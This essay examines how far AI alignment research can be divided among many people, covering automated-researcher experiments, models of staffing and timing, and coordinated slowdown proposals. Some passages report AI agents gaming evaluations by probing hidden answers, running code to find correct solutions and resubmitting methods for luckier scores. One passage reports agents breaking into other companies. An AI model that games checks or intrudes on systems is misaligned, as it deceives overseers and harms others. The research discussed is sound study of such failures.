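Behavioral testing is probably the easiest kind of alignment research to share out. One tester can look for deception while another looks for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and neither needs the other's results. But some testing has to wait however many testers there are, because nobody can study a failure until a model that shows it has been built. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no tests yet because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

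Some interpretability work can be shared out easily, but some may have to be done in sequence. The commenter on Soares's post who thought interpretability might have serial steps gave the example of finding any way to interpret transformers (the type of network behind current language models). Once people have a method, they can apply it to different parts of a network at the same time. But a better method may force them to redo much of that work, so putting many people on it early can waste some of their effort.

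People can also try out training methods separately, but one model eventually has to contain all the fixes. Chen and colleagues warn that mitigating one failure can make another worse. Their example is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change but can also reinforce its existing bad tendencies. Ten separate fixes form 45 pairs that might interfere. The researchers therefore also had agents work on all ten target failures at once. Twelve agents worked on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on a model with 72 billion, for a week each. The agents reduced the failures together, so the interference was manageable in that case.

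Theoretical research is the hardest kind to divide, because people must first agree on what the parts are. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Christiano said that alignment researchers disagreed more than people in established fields and lacked a mature method that everyone expected to make progress. He thought experiments could address two of the field's uncertainties, but he treated how to find an approach that scales as a separate, conceptual question. He did see some convergence, as people who had started from different proposals, such as debate between AI systems, were beginning to run similar experiments.

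In a discussion of how to speed up theory, a commenter with experience in academia guessed that only between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers interested in the same topic would think about a new problem similarly enough, and get along well enough, to make each other more productive. If so, a group of ten has only a 4% to 20% chance of including a good match, while a group of a hundred would include about 5 to 25. Theory could then have increasing returns while the field is small, provided that the right people can find each other. The figures are one person's impression, but they show how a field's work could look impossible to share out simply because the field has so few members.

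### Long individual effort in mathematics and physics

The historical case that alignment research is harder to share out rests on examples like the ones Soares gives, Einstein and Grothendieck. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity in 1907 to the final equations in 1915. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret. It's hard to see how a hundred assistants could have cut either period to a month.

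Both men needed other people, though. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry that the theory required, and Wiles repaired a gap in his proof with his former student Richard Taylor. The mathematician David Hilbert was also close to Einstein's equations by November 1915, so by then the theory didn't depend on a single person.

Mathematicians have also shared out very large problems. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, runs to more than 10,000 pages and had about a hundred contributors. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein set out a program for finishing it that divided the remaining work into steps different people could attempt. This seems to me a better model for alignment theorists to hope for than the lone genius, but Gorenstein could write his program only after years of earlier work had shown what the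 steps were.

These examples are weak evidence that alignment research is harder to share out than capabilities research. People remember the discoverers who worked alone, and nobody can check whether twice as many physicists would have made the same discoveries sooner. Capabilities research may also have long serial steps.

Scientific institutions let one person continue a chain of work that another began. Once referees have checked a theorem, other mathematicians can use it without spending months on the proof. This only helps if the checking is reliable, and in AI research it often isn't. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers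 would have been rejected in a second round of review.

Researchers in both fields publish at such conferences, so both fields have this problem. But researchers who doubt a claim about cheaper training can often run the method and measure the cost. They have to rely much more on other people's judgment when the claim is about which concept of a goal is right.

### Christiano's answer in 2018

Christiano was more optimistic about dividing alignment work. At least one reader took his answer in a 2018 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin as a rejection of the idea that safety research is less parallelizable. Christiano said that raising the amount of technical research done in advance by 10% would be "incredibly cheap". He thought the behavior of people and institutions would matter more, but would be much harder to change. His remark doesn't settle whether safety research is less parallelizable,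 because 10% more research wouldn't necessarily produce 10% more progress.

He also described how an alignment researcher can treat a learning system as a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs and adjusts itself to get better scores. Methods for making such a box pursue the right goal could still apply after capabilities researchers changed what was inside, so people could work on alignment without waiting for each new design.

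Christiano wasn't worried that some of this early work might concern the wrong kind of AI. He said he would be fairly happy if alignment researchers had studied expert systems, an older approach that combines stored rules and facts, and then moved on to the next technique 15 years later. They would have practiced solving concrete problems, and many of the philosophical difficulties would have been the same.

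Christiano's own proposal, iterated amplification, depends on dividing up difficult thinking. A person uses several copies of the current AI system as assistants, and together they supervise the training of a slightly more capable one. Christiano compared this to 20 people overseeing one person who is slightly smarter than any of them. The 20 must split up the job so that together they can judge work that none of them could judge alone, and he called it an open question whether they could. Someone who thinks the hardest insights always need one mind for many years should therefore doubt amplification as well as large alignment teams.

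### Whether alignment is an engineering problem yet

Much of the debate in the comments on Soares's 2022 post was about what stage alignment research had reached. One commenter observed that all his examples came from mathematics or theory, which they called almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineering is usually much easier to share out, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests.

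The reply was that Soares had good reason to choose those examples, because alignment was nowhere near a well-specified engineering problem. Nobody knew what solving it would involve, even in principle. Once somebody worked that out, an enormous number of engineers could help implement and improve the solution in parallel.

The Manhattan Project fits both comments. It pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at once, because nobody could be sure which would work in time. But by then physicists had already discovered nuclear fission, in 1938, and understood that a chain reaction might be possible. The project shows how fast a large workforce can move after such a discovery, but not that the same workforce could have made the discovery sooner.

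Another participant thought alignment did have usable approaches, including amplification, if the aim was only to avoid catastrophe rather than reach utopia. The defender of Soares's view answered that the aim was already that modest, and quoted a passage whose writer would accept an AI system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on what would count as success, but disagreed about whether existing ideas could achieve it.

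A third commenter found Soares's argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory. Perhaps developers could instead find methods that work on current systems for reasons nobody fully understands, then use those systems to help extend the methods to the next generation. This process, which the commenter called "alignment escape velocity", would turn one 25-year chain into many shorter ones. Each round would have to finish before the next generation of AI arrived, so developers would probably have to agree not to build systems faster than they could align them.

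This disagreement matters more for the choice between adding people and allowing more time than any general comparison of theory with engineering. Extra staff should help now if a craft will be enough, but mostly later if the field needs a new framework first.

### Agents working in parallel on alignment problems

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators twice gave teams of AI agents alignment problems with measurable goals. In the first experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This resembles the problem people face when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

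Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours in total, so the agents had far more working time.

The experiment gives some evidence about duplication. Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents, and gave each agent in one team a different broad research direction. The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score, so the usefulness of the ninth agent depended on how the team was organized. Because both teams had nine agents, the comparison can't show how much less a team of three would have achieved.

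In a test at production scale, one of the best methods raised a model's score by only half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't extract a good enough signal from the larger model. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents had worked with.

Chen and colleagues then tried a wider range of problems. They gave each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, to a team of five agents for up to 48 hours. The agents shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behavior. It combined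 three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and for each one the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behavior in almost all of the longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

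Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about two points, the best one would still look about five points better than it was. The experiment shows that agents with many attempts can beat people with one, but it doesn't show what 28 people could do with the same chips, forum and leaderboard.

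Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered for sycophancy. Without the forum where they read each other's results, the five agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. This suggests that the agents gained from sharing results as well as from making more attempts. However, each condition was run only once, and the complete system scored 29.4% in a similar test of the literature survey. The complete system's two scores therefore differed by 6.1 points, about as much as the forum's apparent effect of 6.2 points.

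The two experiments gave different results on whether agents need different directions. Chen and colleagues started five agents on five different human ideas, which didn't improve their results. The agents already converged heavily, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet their scores kept rising. Perhaps they had found a good approach with plenty of room for refinement, and could share that work. The results may also differ because Wen and colleagues assigned only broad directions. When they gave agents specific ideas, generated by an AI model in advance, performance was much worse.

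Anthropic reports in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Some of the labor saved by adding agents to alignment research would therefore have to go into checking their work.

### The selection problem

The researchers chose problems with measurable goals, so these successes don't show that alignment research in general is easy to share out. Wen and colleagues say their task differs from most current alignment research in having a measurable goal. Chen and colleagues give measurability as their first reason for choosing known failures.

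A measurable goal makes work easy to divide. An agent can tell whether its method is better without asking anyone, and the others can adopt that method from a leaderboard without first agreeing on why it works. If each attempt takes half an hour, a team can also make hundreds of failed attempts. Capabilities problems with measurable goals have the same advantages, and agents have also beaten human baselines at speeding up the training of a small language model. Both fields therefore probably contain work that many agents can do at once.

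The fields could still differ in how much of their work is like this. Suppose that 70% of alignment research and 90% of capabilities research has measurable goals and divides perfectly, while extra labor does nothing for the rest. These shares are only illustrative, but Amdahl's law then gives:

| Labor available for the measurable work | Alignment research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
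| 2 times as much | 1.5 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 9.2 times |

The gap is modest when the labor doubles and large when it grows a hundredfold, so a difference in divisibility that hardly affects a career decision today could matter a great deal once automated researchers are plentiful. The calculation assumes that extra people can't help with the unmeasurable work, though they can usually help with some of it, and that they never duplicate each other's measurable work.

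Some alignment researchers are trying to turn more of their field into measurable problems. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. People still seem to matter most in that design work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also tested whether agents can locate where someone has gamed a measure, and current agents didn't do this well enough.

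Poor measures are a serious problem when many agents try to beat them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On coding problems, they ran the code to find out which solutions were correct. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Chen and colleagues used stricter controls and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They admit that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

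Some questions may never get a good measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes important fuzzy tasks that people have trouble supervising. Even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work, automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Adding agents would produce such arguments faster, and copies of one model might all miss the same mistake.

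### Agents working on open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without a fixed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an agent, and asked researchers who had written the paper to review the result. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and further credit for experiments.

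The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and written up weak negative results. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

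More labor probably wouldn't have saved these papers. Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. They could start helpers with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely used them to begin again. Their own AI reviewers gave them plenty of criticism and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model and different software and saw most of the same failures.

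Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the question their own way. Some of the researchers who designed the test are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They acknowledge this, and for that reason published the reviews and supporting materials for others to check. Their results fit the view that measurable goals made the other experiments easier, but the tasks also differed in length, subject and what counted as success.

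The rejections are better evidence of the agents' judgment than of whether people can share the work. The original paper on personas had seven authors and the other had four, so people had divided the work on both questions to some extent. Also, neither question came from mainstream capabilities research. Work on entirely new ways of training AI could be just as open-ended, and agents might fail at it for the same reasons.

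Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models. They could also measure how well research can be shared out by giving some questions to one agent and others to ten, using both alignment and capabilities papers. If the best of ten attempts were much better than a single attempt, extra researchers could help even without a measurable goal. The team would have to read all ten papers to find out, so the test should also count their reading time.

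## How many people should work on safety and how many on capabilities

When a researcher moves from capabilities to safety, the safety field gains a worker and also a little more time. A simple model lets us compare the two gains. Suppose that the amount of safety work done before AGI arrives is

$$W = N_s^{\,a}\,T, \qquad T = \frac{k}{N_c^{\,b}}$$

N_s and N_c are the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, T is the number of years until AGI, and k is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how well each field uses extra people. If duplication is the only obstacle, each exponent equals that field's lambda. The model is only an illustration, and it assumes that the number of researchers in each field stays constant until AGI arrives and that capabilities researchers have a fixed amount of work left.

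Moving one person raises W by a fraction of about

$$\frac{a}{N_s} + \frac{b}{N_c}$$

With 1,000 safety researchers, 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a and b both at 0.7, the gain is 0.07% from joining safety plus 0.007% from leaving capabilities. Someone who joins safety from an unrelated job therefore helps about ten elevenths as much as someone who moves there from a capabilities team, while a capabilities researcher who retires helps about one eleventh as much.

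The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With 900 safety researchers and 2,700 in capabilities, the lowest ratio that the headcounts support, the delay accounts for a quarter of the gain. With the original headcounts, the delay would matter more than the extra labor only if a were below 0.07, meaning that doubling the number of safety researchers would speed up the field by less than 5%.

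We can't use this model to determine how many people should work in each field. It assigns no value to AI's benefits to people, so W keeps rising as people leave capabilities, and the best allocation would always have no one working on capabilities.

### If safety research has a serial minimum

The result changes if safety research is limited by the minimum serial time it needs, because then only delaying AGI helps. If AGI is ten years away, one person leaving capabilities would delay it by 0.007% of that time, or about 6 hours. A thousand people leaving would delay it by about nine months.

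Most people don't know whether such a chain exists or how long it is. Suppose, as before, that the serial part could take anywhere from 5 to 45 years. With ten years left, it has a 12.5% chance of finishing in time, and six more hours raise that chance by 0.014% in relative terms. Suppose also that the parallel part has a 50% chance of finishing, and that each doubling of the total work adds 7.5 percentage points. One more safety researcher then raises that chance by 0.015% in relative terms. So for someone this uncertain, six more hours are worth about as much as that researcher's ten years of labor.

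However, the six-hour delay assumes that the capabilities field doesn't grow. If it grows by 50% a year and safety grows by 21%, one person who moves delays AGI by only about 12 minutes. The person's labor also makes up a smaller share of total safety labor, but it is now worth more than ten times as much as the delay. Individual career choices therefore can't add much time for serial work unless the capabilities field's growth slows.

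### How a developer would divide its researchers

An AI developer wants both safety and capabilities, so it needs a different objective. Suppose it values a 1% gain in safety output as much as a 1% gain in capabilities output, and maximizes

$$N_s^{\,a} \times N_c^{\,b}$$

with a fixed total staff. One more safety researcher raises the product by a/N_s and one more capabilities researcher raises it by b/N_c. At the best split these are equal, so the share of staff who work on safety is

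$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both exponents are 0.7, the share is half. If a is 0.4 because safety work is harder to divide, it falls to 36%.

Adding people is a poor way to help with a problem that they can't easily divide up, even though such a problem may seem to need them most. When a is 0.4, doubling the safety staff raises its yearly output by only 32%, while the same people would have added more to capabilities.

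Starting early helps more. With an a of 0.4, a hundred people working for ten years produce about 63 units of safety work. If the developer waits five years to begin, it needs 566 people to produce as much by the same date, and it pays for 2,830 person-years instead of 1,000. With an a of 0.7, it would need only 269 people. In general, halving the time available multiplies the staff required by 2 to the power 1/a. So if safety research is hard to divide among many people, the developer should employ fewer safety researchers at once, but hire them sooner and give them more years.

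Limited computing power also changes the split, because it makes extra researchers less useful. If labor has a 41% share of the effect on research effort, a lambda of 0.7 in capabilities gives a b of only about 0.29:

| What limits research | a | b | Safety's share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, equal in both fields | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| More duplication in safety | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
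| The same, with scarce computing power in capabilities only | 0.4 | 0.29 | 58% |
| The same, with scarce computing power in both fields | 0.16 | 0.29 | 36% |

Theoretical safety research needs few chips, so the third row may describe it better than the fourth. The fourth row is closer for research that trains many models. With the lower b, each person who leaves capabilities also delays AGI by less, about two and a half hours instead of six.

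If there are ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, 9% of the researchers work on safety. A developer with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7 would choose that split only if it valued a 1% gain in safety less than a fifth as much as a 1% gain in capabilities. A company might well do so, because it keeps most of the profit from a better model but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. That would explain why safety's share is low, but it wouldn't show that a low share is good for everyone else.

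### When to do the work

The model treats a year of safety work as equally useful whenever it is done. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to wait is that it is hard to tell far in advance which research will be useful. A person who spends ten years on making one kind of AI safe may find that developers build another kind, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

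Three of Ord's reasons to start sooner concern work that makes later work more effective. Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, which saves more effort the earlier it happens. Self-improvement includes getting an education and improving an organization in lasting ways. Growth means using labor now to get more labor later, for instance by persuading others to join. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work.

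That figure was reasonable when he wrote, because a survey of experts had put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If a recruit brings in others at the safety field's present growth rate of 21% a year, one person becomes about 117 people after 25 years but only 2.6 after five. So the case for recruiting instead of doing research is much weaker for anyone who expects AGI soon, though it still applies to people who can become mentors quickly.

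The last reason is serial depth, and Ord was less sure of it than of the others. He compared it to building a skyscraper, where each story has to wait for the one below. But he didn't know how many years ahead the research had to start, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's toy model.

Serial depth is a reason to start a project early, while nearsightedness is a reason to wait. If a line of theory takes eight years and AGI is ten years away, researchers can spend at most two years finding out whether it is the right one before they have to start. Waiting for better information is therefore most valuable for short projects, which people can still complete after they get it.

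In 2014 Ord recommended spending about a decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then doing more direct research. That decade is now over. Ord also gave a reason for early research, which Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If AI arrives sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each person's work will matter more.

This effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is five years away and an 80% chance that it is twenty years away. The safety field has done about 3,250 person-years of work so far. If that total keeps growing by 21% a year, it will reach about 8,400 after five years and 147,000 after twenty. By the 1/N rule, an extra person-year done now is worth about 17 times as much if AGI comes early. The early case therefore accounts for about 81% of the expected benefit, despite its 20% probability.

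The 20% comes from Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. His forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks governments prepare too little for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five or more years, such as founding a research field or training students. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive.

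### How much to spend

Charles Jones, whose work on economic growth supplied the equation for idea production, has also estimated how much society should spend on safety, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

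In his model, people give up some consumption now to reduce a single risk of extinction some years later. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

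Jones is more optimistic about what money can do. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending could eventually remove half of that risk, and one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations, and giving them even modest weight raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

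He also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Cutting the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value is enough to make the best amount zero. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

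Jones's figures don't translate directly into numbers of researchers. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. If each researcher cost $500,000, that would pay for 620,000 people, a thousand times the number McAleese counted in technical safety. A thousand times as many researchers would make safety research 126 times as fast if a is 0.7, but only 16 times as fast if a is 0.4. The field also has far too few people to supervise that many. Jones also includes the risk that someone uses AI to make a deadly virus, so much of the money could go to things other than alignment research.

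Jones's model also leaves out the loss from hurrying. Its risk depends only on total spending, so 1.58 years' worth of GDP reduces the risk by the same amount whether society spends it over ten years or five. When the risk is five years away instead of ten, the best yearly share of GDP to spend rises only from 15.8% to 16.9%, and more of the risk remains. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, late spending would achieve even less than the model predicts. If the research requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, late spending might achieve nothing. Jones makes a strong case that society spends far too little, but his estimates don't show how much of the shortfall researchers could make up in a short time.

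### Hiring compared with delay

We can use the first model to ask how many extra safety researchers would achieve as much as a delay. Suppose the field starts with 1,000 people, and the new ones join immediately:

| Years until AGI | Length of delay | Extra safety researchers for the same gain, if a is 0.7 | If a is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 150 | 270 |
| 10 | 2 years | 300 | 580 |
| 3 | 1 year | 510 | 1,050 |
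| 3 | 2 years | 1,070 | 2,590 |

If AGI is ten years away and safety work divides fairly well among people, hiring can make up for not having a one-year delay. The field already grows by more than 150 people a year. If AGI is three years away, the field would have to grow by half at once to match a one-year delay, or double if a is 0.4. It couldn't absorb that many people in time, so a delay is more valuable when AGI is closer. If safety work takes a minimum number of years however many people do it, and AGI would arrive before then, no amount of hiring can replace a delay.

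The delay would be hard to achieve. If AGI is three years away, about a third of all capabilities researchers would have to quit to postpone it by a year. If scarce computing power already limits the value of their work, more than 60% would have to quit. That many researchers are unlikely to quit individually, so gaining an extra year would require companies to slow down together. Limits on computing power, like those Larsen and Dean propose, would slow progress more directly than a loss of staff.

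A tax on AI chips could combine the two approaches. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested such a tax to fund safety research. It would pay for more safety researchers and make capabilities research more expensive, though safety researchers who train models would need an exemption.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, AI company employees published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces most of the text, in which the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They want society to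 have "the option to buy time", but they did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the companies to work together. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for coordination that month.

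More time would also help governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments can't speed up legislation much by hiring more people, so they, like alignment researchers, could benefit more from an extra year than from extra staff.

The usual objection to a company slowing down alone is that this only lets its competitors pass it. Suppose four equal companies each have a quarter of the capabilities researchers, and AGI is three years away. If one stops and the others had been relying on its ideas, AGI is delayed by about eight months under the first model. If each company uses only its own ideas, the other three reach AGI on schedule. The company that cared enough to stop also no longer has a leading model to study or much influence over how others deploy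 theirs.

Jones describes this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that AI will arrive whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than its rivals, so it should stay in the race. This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but not against a joint slowdown, which would let every company keep its place. But each company would have to trust the others to comply, which is why the signatories want tools for coordination in place before anyone tries to use them.

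A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this one of the more attractive options because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, which may be enough for extra testing but would do little for research that takes years.

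Slowing capabilities research also doesn't guarantee more safety research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, it gave most of the freed computing power to other models. A slowdown would do more for safety if companies also moved staff and chips to safety research. Together, these changes would increase N_s and T in the first model.

### Whether to wait for newer models

Another objection is that safety researchers make slow progress until they have the right systems to study, so time gained now may be worth little. Bostrom distinguishes the period before anyone has AGI from the period when AGI exists but its developers have not yet deployed it. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period. In the second, researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about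 another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

If Christiano is right, a late pause is worth much more than an early one. He guesses that a year's slowdown early on would leave a lasting delay of only four to six months. If safety research became three times as fast once AGI existed, a one-year pause then would allow as much progress as three years does today, which is six to nine times as much as the early slowdown would allow.

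Bostrom chose these phases as plausible assumptions, not measurements of safety research. They also leave out serial depth. If a theory takes ten years of sequential work to develop, researchers can't complete it during a one-year pause, even if they learn much more from the finished system. The fast early progress is most believable for testing, control and other work that people or AI systems can do in parallel.

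His simplest model assumes that AGI is available now and asks how long to wait before launching it. To maximize the life expectancy of people alive today, the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching immediately and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ without AGI and m₁ with it. Bostrom uses 1 in 40 for the first and 1 in 1,400 for the second, because he expects a successful superintelligence to cure aging. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

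| Risk from launching now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it need not last long if progress is very fast. The formula also shows that hiring more safety researchers makes each year of waiting more useful, though it doesn't remove the reason to wait. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. If the field doubled and its lambda were 0.7, the best delay would shorten from 9.4 years to 8.2, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 12%.

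These results depend heavily on what counts as a cost of waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligent AI built that year would have carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile unless it adds more than one percentage point a year to other risks to humanity's survival. The estimate for natural risks such as asteroids is only 0.0001% a year, though dangerous new technologies could add much more.

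Bostrom's criterion gives the opposite answer with the same guess. If the risk is 50% today, launching now gives people an average of about 700 more years of life, while waiting a year for the risk to fall to 49% gives them about 697, because some of them die in the meantime. The two approaches disagree because Bostrom's counts ordinary deaths and the other counts only threats to humanity as a whole. Bostrom acknowledges that he left out future generations, and that including them could matter a great deal. Anyone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should accept much longer delays than he recommends.

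Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such a case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

The advice to hurry depends on the lives that earlier AGI could save. The greater value of a late pause isn't itself a reason to hurry, since developers could go slowly now and still pause later. Hurrying would also be bad for safety if the later pause never happened, because developers would have given up years of ordinary research for a period of fast progress that competition then cut short.

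But an early slowdown also has risks. Bostrom warns that if people stop too soon and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to stop when it matters. Research could move to less careful companies or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly afterward. These are good reasons to prefer a slowdown that covers the main competitors and limits the growth of computing power for capabilities research, rather than one that only delays the release of new models.

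Bostrom thinks that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were close to being built, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centers were idle. Inspection methods would have to be ready on the first day, because a pause of a few months would end before anyone could develop them.
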